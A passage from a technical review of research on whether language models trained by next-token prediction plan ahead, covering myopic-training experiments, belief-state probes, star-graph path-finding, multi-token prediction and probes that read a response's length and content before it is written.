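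Wu and colleagues tested a less artificial task, multiplication, by training models with the architecture of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on ten million products of numbers with up to eight digits. The ordinary and myopic models were both almost perfect when the first number had at most three digits. When the first number had four digits and the second had eight, the ordinary model got 99% right and the myopic model got 26%. Both failed completely when both numbers had eight digits.

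They then varied how many zeros they padded the numbers with. Predicting another padding zero takes almost no computation, which leaves a model free to do part of the multiplication at those positions. On numbers with up to five digits, the ordinary model did better when the numbers were padded to ten digits, and got 99% of the five-by-five-digit products right. The myopic model's score on those products fell from 39% to 5%. Wu and colleagues think the longer input also made it harder for the myopic model to find the right digits, so lack of preparation doesn't explain the whole drop. But the ordinary model's improvement is hard to explain unless it uses the padding positions for something other than predicting zeros.

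### How much preparation helps with ordinary text

These tasks show that next-token training can produce pre-caching when a task requires it, but ordinary text may not often require it. To test this, Wu and colleagues trained ordinary and myopic versions of the 124-million-weight GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens from MS MARCO, a reading-comprehension dataset. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 nats and the myopic one 3.40. This gap of 0.12 nats means that the ordinary model gave the correct token about 13% more probability, on a geometric average.

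A model given only the current token had a loss of 5.33. Compared with that, access to the earlier text lowered the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 nats and the myopic model's by 1.93 nats, or 94% as much, through breadcrumbs alone. On longer texts from books, the myopic model did better than the ordinary model over the first few tokens, when there was little earlier text to use, and then fell behind.

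The gap could be small even if the model gave up a lot of accuracy on the next token and regained it on later ones. Wu and colleagues checked this with another model that read its past hidden states from the trained ordinary model. Because it didn't have to prepare those states itself, it could use all its capacity to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. They concluded that GPT-2 mostly leaves breadcrumbs, meaning that the features it computes to predict the next token also help with later ones.

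They then tested Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. From 70 million upward, the myopia gap grew with size, and they concluded that preparation becomes significant in the larger models. This evidence is weaker than the GPT-2 result. Training the large models from scratch would have taken far more text, so they started from finished checkpoints and continued with either ordinary or myopic training on ten million sequences. The checkpoints came from ordinary training, so the myopic models started with whatever preparation was already in their weights. The gap therefore depends partly on how much of that preparation the short myopic run disrupted. The sequences were also only 64 tokens long, so the test could not measure preparation for tokens further ahead than that.

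GPT-2 and the Pythia models are base models, so no chat training can account for these results.

The myopia gap does not measure planning, though. In the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", a representation of "accountant" at the word "is" helps to predict the next word, "an". Myopic training keeps the reward for this representation because the reward comes from the loss at that same position. Two tokens later, the model can use the same representation to write the noun. Wu and colleagues would count that as a breadcrumb, but it is also the standard example of backward planning. The more a later word affects the words before it, the less a model needs pre-caching to learn to represent it early. Myopic training removes the reward for preparation that has no present use, such as choosing a rhyme at a line break when the first few words of the line don't depend on it.

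### Later work on pre-caching

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a third reason why a hidden state may contain information that doesn't help predict the next token. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that is useful at position 30 may also run at position 5, where it serves no purpose. They call this circuit sharing. Finding such information is therefore not enough to establish pre-caching, since the model may have learned the computation for use at another position.

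In one of the paper's toy tasks, the model reads ten random tokens and must then output the token that most often followed "A". In the natural solution, the first layer marks every token that comes after an "A", and a later layer counts the marked tokens. The marks don't help predict the random tokens, so myopic training doesn't reward a model for making them, and circuit sharing can't make up for their absence. Ordinary models got about 99% right and myopic models 76%.

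Rofin and colleagues found a much larger myopia gap on text than Wu and colleagues had. Their four-layer models, trained on simple children's stories, had a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap of 0.76 nats is more than six times GPT-2's, even though the models are much smaller, so the gap doesn't simply grow with model size.

Part of the difference may come from how the two teams removed the off-diagonal terms. Before attention uses an earlier hidden state, the network converts it into a key, which determines how relevant it is, and a value, which carries the information. In Wu and colleagues' version, later losses still train the weights that do this conversion. Rofin and colleagues block the gradient after the conversion, so their myopic models also get less training in looking up earlier information. Some of the 0.76 nats probably reflects poor lookup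 rather than missing preparation.

Probes could identify parts of speech and grammatical roles about as well from the myopic models as from the ordinary ones. The off-diagonal terms contributed more to a feature that tracked how far into the story a passage was, which fits the idea that preparing for later tokens matters more for the structure of a text than for its syntax.

Rofin and colleagues also studied Google's Gemma 2 2B language model without retraining it. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a hidden state into features. They removed one feature at a time and measured the ratio between the effect on the next prediction and the effects on later ones. Features with very high or very low ratios were more likely than others to concern code or the formal structure of a text. They then trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead.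 Features with mostly delayed effects contributed less to this map than those with mostly immediate effects.

They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs and conclude that lookahead in language models doesn't come from implicit planning. Calling the evidence strong is reasonable for the kind of lookahead that a linear map can detect. But the conclusion about planning doesn't follow, because a planned noun that changes the article before it also has an immediate effect.

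Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, tested whether predicting the next token and storing information for later ones interfere with each other. They start from the same double sum and call the diagonal terms "prediction" and the off-diagonal terms "state". Their network takes two steps for each token. In the first it reads the token and stores information for later positions, and in the second it predicts the next token. The network discards the second step's hidden states after a short window, so they can't serve as long-term storage. Its loss was lower than a standard transformer's by 0.042 nats at 53 million weights and by 0.068 nats at 1.68 billion.

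Most of that growth seems to come from the extra step. In a control model with the same extra step but no separation between the jobs, the improvement went from 0.021 to 0.048 nats. That leaves about 0.02 nats for the separation at every size tested. So predicting the next token and preparing for later ones do compete, but in these experiments the competition makes next-token prediction only slightly worse, and the effect doesn't grow with size. Wu and colleagues found a similar effect of 0.02 nats for GPT-2 with a different method. A small effect doesn't mean that there is little preparation, however, since a network with spare capacity could do a lot of it without predicting the next token much worse.

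### Keeping track of a hidden process

The myopia gap measures how much preparing for later tokens improves a model's predictions, but doesn't identify what the model stores. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) worked out what information a perfect predictor would need, then looked for it inside small transformers.

They generated their training data with hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a simple machine with a few internal states. At each step it emits a token and moves to another state, with fixed probabilities. The transformer sees only the tokens. An observer who knows the machine's rules but can't see its state can still give each state a probability, and this set of probabilities is the observer's belief. After each token, the observer updates it by

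new belief in state B = (sum over states A of old belief in A × probability that A emits this token and moves to B) / (overall probability of this token)

The simplest example is a process that outputs a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats this cycle forever. It has three states, "zero", "one" and "random", each named after what comes next. At first the observer doesn't know where in the cycle the process is, and so assigns each state a probability of 1/3.

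Suppose the first token is a 1. The process may have been in the state "one", which always emits a 1 and moves to "random". This path has a probability of 1/3. Or it may have been in "random", which emits a 1 half the time and moves to "zero", with a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The overall probability of a 1 is therefore 1/2, and dividing by it gives the new belief: 2/3 for "random" and 1/3 for "zero". Repeating the calculation gives

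| Tokens so far | Belief in "zero" | Belief in "one" | Belief in "random" | Chance that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The chance that the next token is 0 is the same after "1, 0" as after "0, 1", so a model doesn't need to distinguish these two pasts to predict it. But if the next token is 0, the one after it is certain to be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A predictor that didn't distinguish the pasts and gave each option a probability of one half would lose 0.69 nats on that later token, which it could have predicted with certainty.

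Shai and colleagues argue from cases like this that a good next-token predictor needs to keep everything in the past that bears on any part of the future. This follows mathematically for recurrent networks, which carry a single state from token to token. They acknowledge that it doesn't follow for transformers, which can use attention to look at earlier tokens again when the difference starts to matter. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out that standard next-token training doesn't guarantee that a transformer's final hidden state contains a full belief. They show that an ideal model would have one if training also required it to predict its own next hidden state. Experiments are therefore needed to find out what ordinary training produces.

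Shai and colleagues trained four-layer transformers whose hidden states contained 64 numbers. Their first process, Mess3, has three states and three tokens, and its possible beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. A linear probe on the last layer reproduced this fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical error of roughly 0.02 in a belief. The fit improved during training and held up when the probe was fitted on 20% of the inputs and tested on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the fractal was not an artifact of the probe.

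In Mess3, however, different beliefs also give different odds for the next token. The model needs those beliefs for its immediate prediction, so this result doesn't show whether training prepares the model for later tokens.

Their second process tests that by emitting two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer who knows where a cycle starts doesn't need the first bit to predict the second, but does need it to predict the third. The process has 36 possible beliefs, and many of them give the same odds for the next token. Shai and colleagues found that the distances between the true beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in the distances between beliefs read from the model. Distances between the next-token odds accounted for only 31%. The transformer had therefore kept distinctions that did not affect its next prediction.

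However, the probe succeeded only when it read the hidden states of all the layers joined together. The final layer was expected to lose some distinctions, because the network converts it directly into next-token odds, but the beliefs weren't readable from any other single layer either. Attention at a given layer reads only one layer's hidden states, so a later position would have to gather the belief in pieces. Joining the layers also gives the probe more numbers, and so more freedom to find a fit, and the shuffling test doesn't rule that out here because it was done on Mess3. So the model had kept the information, but perhaps not as a compact belief that later computations could simply read. Shai and colleagues also did no steering, and they say they haven't tested whether the network updates its beliefs by the observer's rule.

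### From small processes to larger models

These processes have three to five states and two or three tokens. A belief about everything that matters in ordinary text would need far more numbers than a hidden state contains. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes into a single stream of tokens. A belief about all five together can vary in 242 dimensions, but the trained transformer used about 10, because it tracked each process separately. This makes larger beliefs more feasible, but it doesn't repeat the test with the random bits, because each belief again corresponds to its own next-token odds. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that recurrent networks, like transformers, represent beliefs in a linear form.

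The board game Othello is a harder test, because two positions can allow the same legal moves now and still lead to different games. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) took models trained on sequences of moves and trained them further on small datasets whose labels depended only on the state of the board. They then looked at how the models extended those labels to new inputs. The models tended to treat boards with the same legal next moves as equivalent.

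Rofin and colleagues' experiments help explain this. They divided the occupied squares of each board into those that affect the legal next moves and those that don't. Their probes read the squares that don't affect the next move less well, but still better than chance. The diagonal part of the gradient clearly helped only with the first kind of square, and pre-caching clearly helped only with the second. Circuit sharing helped with both. Training evidently preserves information that matters only later, but less reliably than information that matters now. This fits the random-bit result better than it fits the claim that a transformer keeps everything it might need.

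Nobody knows the true hidden process behind natural text, so Jerpelea (2026) added a known one to generated text in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while software steered it with one of eight vectors. The active vector changed about every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea trained a 110-million-weight transformer from scratch on this text. A linear probe accounted for 49% of the variation in an ideal observer's beliefs about which vector was active. The probe identified the active vector 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for the ideal observer.

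The model achieved much of this success by recognising the vector from its effects on the words. A control model trained on text in which the vector jumped to any of the other seven had never seen the ring, but it still reached 41%. The original model's eight-point lead probably reflects knowledge of which vector tends to follow which. The lead disappeared when Jerpelea looked only at tokens before the first change, where that knowledge is useless. This is decent evidence that a model trained on text-like data can track a hidden variable. But breadcrumbs could account for the whole result, because the vector affects every token and knowing it always helps predict the next one.

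Evidence from full-sized models is more limited. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that might together encode a belief, and found 13 candidates. In five of them, the combination predicted next tokens better than any single feature did on some samples. Only one of the five also scored higher on steering than all the randomly assembled control groups, and it seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person. Levinson calls the findings preliminary. Even if they hold up, a model needs grammatical person to predict the very next word, so tracking it doesn't show that the model is preparing for later tokens.

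A model can also store useful information without choosing a goal and writing towards it. In the sine task, the model keeps numbers that it may need later, but it has no goal. Beliefs about a hidden process don't require a goal either. After "0, 1" in the repeating process, a model with the right belief can tell that a random bit comes next and then a 0. If changing that belief also changed the later 0, this would meet the causal definition of forward planning, but Shai and colleagues didn't try changing the belief. Even that wouldn't show backward planning, because the coming 0 has no bearing on the random bit before it. Testing for backward planning requires a task where several first steps look equally good but only one leads to the goal.

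## A path-finding task on which next-token training fails

The best-known technical objection to next-token prediction is that errors compound. At 1% error per token, only 37% of 100-token answers are right all the way through. LeCun (2024), then chief AI scientist at Meta, put the general formula on a lecture slide:

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

Here n is the length of the answer, and e is the chance that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. LeCun concluded that models that generate text one token at a time are "doomed" without a major redesign, and repeated this in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Versions of the argument go back to at least 2006.

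The algebra is right, but it depends on three strong assumptions, listed in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026): every token has the same chance of error, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption. The third assumption is probably the weakest. As a commenter argues in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a model that reasons in writing can put down a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it. For example, a model might have a 1% chance of going wrong at each token and, once wrong, a 5% chance at each token of getting back on track. After 100 tokens, it would be on track about 83% of the time, and this would stay about the same for longer answers.

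LeCun could defend the formula by replying that a mistake the model later corrects never took the answer outside the correct set, so it doesn't count towards e. But e is then the chance of a mistake that can't be corrected, which may be far lower than the ordinary error rate and needn't be the same at every token.

The bigger problem for the question of planning is that the formula describes generation and assumes an accurate predictor. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a task on which next-token training doesn't produce one.

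### A start node, several arms and one goal

The task is to find a path through a star graph. Several arms of equal length lead out from a start node, and the goal is at the end of one of them. A small example with two arms is

7 → 3 → 9 → 4

7 → 5 → 1 → 8

where the start is 7 and the goal is 8. The model doesn't see this picture. It gets the edges in random order, then the start and the goal:

1→8, 7→3, 5→1, 9→4, 7→5, 3→9; start 7, goal 8

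It should answer "7, 5, 1, 8". The numbers are arbitrary labels that change from graph to graph, so a model can't learn that 5 is usually a good choice.

Only the first step requires a decision. Both 3 and 5 are next to the start, and nothing near them shows which one leads to 8. But working backwards from 8 is easy. The only edge into 8 comes from 1, and the only edge into 1 comes from 5, so the first step must be to 5. A model that works backwards before it writes "5" is using a later token to choose an earlier one.

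During training, teacher forcing shows the model the correct path so far before each prediction:

| Path shown so far | Correct next node | What the model needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | Find out which arm ends at 8 |
| 7, 5 | 1 | Copy the end of the only edge that starts at 5 |
| 7, 5, 1 | 8 | Copy the end of the only edge that starts at 1 |

After the first node, the model can predict each later node correctly by looking up one edge, without knowing where the goal is. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to cues from its trainer.

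A model that uses the cheat and guesses the first node has a loss of log 2, or 0.69 nats, on that node and almost nothing on the rest. Looking ahead would bring that loss down to zero. Planning therefore lowers the loss, and the best possible next-token predictor would plan. If training fails anyway, it's because gradient descent doesn't find that solution.

Bachmann and Nagarajan explain why it might not. To get the first node right, the model has to do several lookups in a row, and one wrong lookup ruins the answer. If it had ten candidate operations for each of four steps, there would be 10,000 combinations. Almost all of them would do no better than guessing, even those that were nearly right, so there would be no signal for gradient descent to follow toward the correct one.

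Learning easier steps first would normally help with this. In the example, predicting the 1 from the goal takes one lookup, and a model that had learned to do that would need only one more lookup to reach the 5. But under teacher forcing, the model already sees the 5 when it predicts the 1, so it can copy an edge and never has to start from the goal. Once it learns this shortcut, predicting the 1 no longer provides the training signal that would have taught it the easier steps.

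### Accuracy on new graphs

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-Mini, a 12-layer transformer, from random weights, and GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer transformer, from its pretrained weights. They also trained Mamba, a recurrent network, to check that the problem wasn't specific to transformers. Each training set had 200,000 graphs of one size, and the models were tested on new graphs of the same size. In most cases the models fitted the training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs they did no better than picking an arm at random. On graphs with two arms of five nodes each, counting the start node, GPT-Mini got 49.8% of the paths right, GPT-2 Large 48.9% and Mamba 48.5%.

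The results for GPT-2 Large, in percent, were

| Arms | Nodes in path | Guessing | Ordinary training | Whole path hidden | Path reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

To check that the models were using the cheat, the experimenters gave them a randomly chosen neighbour of the start as the first node. The models followed the arm containing that node to its end at least 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal, except on graphs with 20 arms, where training went badly for other reasons. Given the correct first node, GPT-Mini completed paths of up to 40 nodes almost perfectly, so compounding errors weren't the problem.

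The last two columns show the results of changing the training. In the "whole path hidden" version, which they call teacherless training, they replaced the revealed path with dummy tokens, so the model had to predict every node from the graph alone. The cheat no longer worked, and the easy lookups from the goal became useful again. GPT-2 Large learned the nodes nearest the goal first and worked back to the start. But it failed completely on the longest paths and on graphs with 20 arms. GPT-Mini solved only the smallest graph, and Mamba solved none.

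Models did much better when trained to write the path in reverse. This was still next-token training with teacher forcing, but the reversed task doesn't require planning. A model that writes "8, 1, 5, 7" has only one node it can move to at each step, because only one edge leads into each node.

The teacherless results show that GPT-2 Large can represent a solution that looks ahead, at least on graphs with up to ten arms of five nodes, but ordinary training didn't produce it. Next-token training can therefore fail to produce planning even when the network could represent it and it would lower the loss. This counts against any argument that infers that a model plans just because planning would improve its predictions.

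The experiments don't establish that next-token training always fails on such tasks. Bachmann and Nagarajan had no formal proof, tested no model larger than GPT-2 Large, and said it was unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text generation.

### Easier steps make the task learnable

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, tested whether small transformers could learn the task under teacher forcing. The baseline model still couldn't learn graphs of nine nodes, even after training on 100 million fresh graphs. Frydenlund then made several small changes to the task, many of which made it learnable.

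One change hid some of the revealed nodes at random, which sometimes blocks the cheat and so fits Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation. But another change left the cheat fully available. Frydenlund named a random node on the arm as the goal, instead of always naming the end, and the model still had to write out the whole arm. When the named node was close to the start, finding the first step took only a lookup or two. The model could learn these cases and then extend the method to longer ones. Training on a mixture of arm lengths also worked, probably for the same reason.

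So the cheat alone isn't enough to cause the failure. Bachmann and Nagarajan also found evidence for this when they trained GPT-2 Large to output only the first node, which left nothing to cheat on, and it still guessed. The model lacks a series of easier problems that lead up to the hard one. The original task's design removes them because every graph in a training set has arms of the same length, the goal is always at the far end, and teacher forcing supplies the intermediate steps.

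Part of the difficulty comes from the order of the edges. A transformer can attend only to earlier tokens, so it must connect two edges differently depending on which comes first. When Frydenlund kept the edges of each arm in order but still mixed the arms together, the model learned the task without any other help.

Frydenlund also asked models to match the first node of every arm with its last node before answering. The models learned to list the nodes at one end but usually couldn't match them with the nodes at the other, and only 4 of 80 runs succeeded. Frydenlund concludes that following an arm from one end to the other is the hard part, and questions whether this is a planning problem. Once the model knows where each arm leads, choosing the right one is trivial. But following the arms is also how a model would look ahead in this task, so the kind of lookahead that is hard to learn here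 is a long chain of lookups with no training signal for the steps in between.

All of the repairs also worked less well on larger graphs. In a setup closer to Bachmann and Nagarajan's, with a fixed training set and 100 possible labels, naming a random goal succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs. Frydenlund showed that a model can learn the task through next-token training, but not that it does so reliably.

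### Moving part of the future forward

*Looking beyond the next token* kept the architecture and the next-token loss but changed the data. Half of its training examples include a later part of the text copied to an earlier position, with special markers around it. In the small star graph, the answer "7, 5, 1, 8" would become "7, (1), 5, 1, 8". The model now has to predict the 1 before it has seen the 5, so it can't copy the next edge and has to look up the node before the goal. After that, one more lookup gives the 5.

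Llama-3.2-1B, a base model with a billion weights, guessed on every graph when trained on ordinary data. When trained on the rearranged data, it perfectly solved graphs with 2, 5 and 20 arms of five nodes each, even when it generated the path normally, without writing the marked part first. On graphs with two arms of ten nodes each, its accuracy was still about 50% with normal generation, but one version of the method reached 91% when the model first wrote its own marked part.

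This is a cleaner test of the next-token objective than teacherless training, because the objective stays the same. It shows that the failure depends on what the training text makes the model predict and in what order. But the researchers knew that the first node was the hard one and put the hint just before it, while ordinary text doesn't mark its decision points.

In an appendix experiment, a larger base model, Llama-3.2-3B, perfectly solved 2-arm and 5-arm graphs with five-node paths after plain next-token training on ordinary data. GPT-2 Large had done no better than chance on these sizes. The 3B model still performed at chance on graphs with 20 arms or ten-node paths. Its earlier training on a great deal of text may have taught it useful operations. Bachmann and Nagarajan had allowed for this possibility, reasoning that a model that already tends to repeat the same lookup has far fewer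 combinations to search through. The model was trained by next-token prediction both before and during the experiment, so the failure on small star graphs isn't a general limit of the method.

### How far ahead larger models can look

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how the limit changes with the length of the arms in *The Depth Ceiling*. They trained models to output only the first node, using arms of a single length in each run so that no model could learn easier cases first. They counted a length as solved if a model did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of arms.

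A small transformer with 1.6 million weights, trained from scratch, solved the task when the path ran three nodes beyond the start but failed when it ran four. This is consistent with the complete failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan reported, although Xu and colleagues contrast the two results. The shortest paths in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments had five nodes including the start, which is four beyond it, the length at which the small transformer also failed.

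Among larger models, fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o reached five nodes. GPT-5.4, which Xu and colleagues couldn't fine-tune, reached seven when they put worked examples in the prompt and turned off its written reasoning. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 have had post-training, so their scores don't show what next-token training produced by itself. Size alone doesn't explain the results, because Qwen2.5-7B failed at four nodes, which the smaller Llama-3.2-3B had solved. However, the setups differed, and the Llama model had learned to write the full path.

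Training failed abruptly as the arms got longer. When Xu and colleagues trained models on arms of six, seven or eight nodes, accuracy never rose above guessing. Yet models that had learned from shorter arms could solve arms of up to eight nodes without further training. So the networks could carry out the longer computation but couldn't learn it from long examples alone. This is good evidence for Bachmann and Nagarajan's account of why training fails, since their argument implies that a model makes no partial progress until it gets every lookup right.

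The obstacle disappeared when the training answers included the path traced back from the goal. Models then learned to solve graphs that required 20 steps of lookahead after only 20 training updates. Because this planning is explicit, the result doesn't show how far a model can look ahead without writing out the steps.

### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction changes the objective instead of the data. The network gets additional outputs, called heads, which use the same hidden states to predict tokens further ahead. With k heads, the loss at position t is

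loss = average over m from 1 to k of −log p_m(token t+m | tokens 1 to t)

where p_m is the probability from head m. With k = 1 this is ordinary next-token training. After training, developers can ignore the extra heads and generate one token at a time as usual. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, used a version of this method, so not every recent base model has had only next-token training.

In the small graph, the second head at the start node has to predict the 1 without seeing the 5. Looking up the node before the goal helps with this, but copying an edge from the revealed path doesn't. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, found that one extra head raised accuracy from 50% to 100% on graphs with two arms of five nodes, using half a million training graphs. Accuracy with next-token training stayed at 50% however much data they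 used.

Another experiment tested whether the extra head helps only by blocking the cheat. It used a tree in which every node on the way to the goal has two branches, so the model has to make a real choice each time. On this tree, next-token training improved with more data and larger models, as one would expect if the cheat had been part of the problem. Multi-token training still did better in most settings, especially with little data or small models.

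The benefit varied a lot on other tasks. On Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 60% with next-token training to 65% with seven heads. On 3-SAT, where the model assigns true or false to variables so that a set of conditions all hold, accuracy rose from 10% to 87%. In both tasks, early choices can make a solution impossible.

Huang and colleagues explain the effect with a proof about a simplified two-layer transformer. The transformer must find the path through a star graph with two arms and only one node between the start and the goal. It can do this if the first layer attends to the goal and the second finds the edge leading into it. With next-token training, the first layer gets its training signal through the second, which initially weights all positions equally. The resulting gradient pushes the first layer's attention away from the goal.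 The extra head bypasses the second layer and trains the first directly to attend to the goal. Once the first layer does so, the second can learn to find the edge.

This proves that gradient descent can miss a solution that is available to the network. But it may not explain the failures of full-sized transformers, because the simplification may be partly responsible. The simplified network fails on paths of three nodes, which Bachmann and Nagarajan say ordinary models can easily learn because the answer is just the node before the goal. Xu and colleagues left this length out of their tests because it needs no lookahead. However, Huang and colleagues found similar attention patterns in a standard eight-layer transformer trained with extra heads on larger graphs.

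Multi-token prediction doesn't always solve the task either. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), models with four heads failed on graphs with five arms of five nodes each, while a model trained to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they would appear solved them perfectly. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens in many different orders, also reached nearly perfect accuracy on graphs with five arms, while a next-token model again guessed. These methods all sometimes require the model to predict a late node before it has seen the earlier ones.

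### What models compute before they write the path

Accuracy doesn't show whether a model prepared later parts of its answer in advance. *Internal Planning in Language Models* compared the hidden states of models trained with the two objectives. Its path-finding graphs had two correct paths from start to goal and one decoy path. Short paths had four nodes and long ones six.

The team trained another network to compress all the hidden states from the prompt into one of a limited set of codes. They did the same with the last layer's hidden state at each token of the answer. They then measured the mutual information between the codes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If knowing the prompt's code greatly reduces uncertainty about the hidden state five tokens later, the model may have prepared for that token before writing any of the answer.

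On sentences from an artificial grammar, the mutual information dropped to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token. On path-finding, it stayed high along the path. For short paths, it was even higher at the second intermediate node than at the first, which would make sense if the models worked backwards from the goal. This happened with both training objectives. So the horizon depends on the task, and models trained only on next tokens can carry information about later parts of the answer when the task requires it.

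To measure branch awareness, the team looked at answers the model got right and asked whether the prompt's code also carried information about the correct path it hadn't used. They compared this with the information about the decoy:

| | Accuracy, short paths | Unused path ÷ decoy, short | Accuracy, long paths | Unused path ÷ decoy, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token training | 0.92 | 7.60 | 0.60 | 1.45 |
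| Multi-token training | 0.88 | 6.29 | 0.85 | 1.82 |

All the ratios are above 1, so both kinds of model kept more information about the other correct path than about the decoy. This is consistent with a predictor that keeps track of several possible continuations. Multi-token training helped on long paths but not on short ones, and the team found no consistent difference between the two training objectives in how the models plan internally.

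If all three paths leave the start node, a model that picks one at random and follows it will be right two-thirds of the time. The 0.92 accuracy on short paths would then be evidence of lookahead, but the 0.60 on long paths would not. This would match the results for Xu and colleagues' small transformer, which could handle arms with three nodes beyond the start (the length of the short paths here) but not five (the length of the long ones).

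Mutual information is also not enough to show planning under the causal definition. The prompt lists the edge into the goal, so the model's hidden states could carry information about the node before the goal even if that information doesn't affect the model's first step. The team didn't change the hidden states to see whether the path changed.

### From star graphs to stories

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same failure affects fiction. In their example, Bob betrays his friend Alex, then reveals as he dies that he was a double agent and passes on the secrets that defeat the Evil King. The writer needs to know that Bob is a double agent when writing the betrayal. But during training, a model already has the betrayal and the confession as input when it predicts the ending, so it can learn to write endings that fit what came before and may never learn to write a betrayal that prepares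 for the ending. Bachmann and Nagarajan expect such a model to generate twists at random and then force an explanation on them.

*Looking beyond the next token* didn't test this idea, and its closest experiment gives it little support. That experiment trained models on short children's stories with later sentences copied to earlier points in the text. When a model was given a goal sentence, GPT-4 preferred its stories to those of a prompted next-token model 77% of the time. Without a specified goal, GPT-4 preferred them only 40% of the time. Practice at predicting later sentences made the model easier to direct but didn't improve the stories it wrote without a goal. However, simple children's stories may not contain many twists that need preparing.

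Ordinary text also differs from a star graph in ways that should make planning easier to learn. The graph's labels are arbitrary, its arms look the same until the goal, and every problem in a training set is equally hard. Text has clues along the way, and it mixes short dependencies with long ones, much like the mixtures of arm lengths that helped Frydenlund's models. Choosing "an" before "accountant", or finding a rhyme for "fright", doesn't require a chain of arbitrary lookups. If the star-graph results carry over to text, they suggest that models are more likely to learn short-range plans like these than long-range ones, such as planning a betrayal in a novel that only makes sense fifty pages later.

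## Reading a response's length and content before it is written

If a language model plans its reply, its hidden states should contain some trace of the plan before it writes the first token. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for such traces in four chat models and their base models, so their results are also evidence about whether any planning comes from pretraining.

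In an earlier study, *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) looked just a few tokens ahead. They took a single hidden state from GPT-J-6B, a base model with six billion weights, and tried to recover the tokens that the model would write next. Their best method copied the state into a different prompt, optimised for the purpose, and let the model continue. It got the token after the next one right more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a guess based on counts of token pairs. But the method also gave the model the true tokens in between, so the model may have predicted "York", for example, partly from the word "New". They also tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text.

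### A probe on the end of the prompt

In one of Dong and colleagues' tasks, the prompt gives the first sentence of a story, such as "Once upon a time, there was a big car named Dependable," and asks for one more sentence that introduces a new animal. One model wrote that Dependable was cruising down the highway and met a chatty parrot. The researchers recorded the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained a probe to predict the animal from it, in this case the parrot. The model always took its most probable token, so each prompt had only one response to predict.

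They did this for six properties, each with two datasets:

| Property | What the model has to do | What the probe predicts | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Answer a general request | Number of tokens | UltraChat, AlpacaEval |
| Reasoning steps | Solve a math problem in numbered steps | Number of steps, up to 8 | GSM8K, MATH |
| Story animal | Add a sentence with a new animal | Which of four animals | TinyStories, ROCStories |
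| Multiple-choice answer | Explain briefly, then choose | Which option | CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA |
| Answer confidence | Analyse a hard question, then choose | Whether the choice is correct | MedMCQA, ARC-Challenge |
| Factual consistency | Discuss a statement, then take a position on it | Whether the position fits the facts | CREAK, FEVER |

"Answer confidence" is a slightly misleading name, because the probe predicts whether the model will be right, however confident it is.

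The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer. For each task, the team tried every layer of the language model and several probe sizes, and kept the best combination. Probes with 8 to 32 hidden units did about as well as larger ones, so the information takes little computation to extract.

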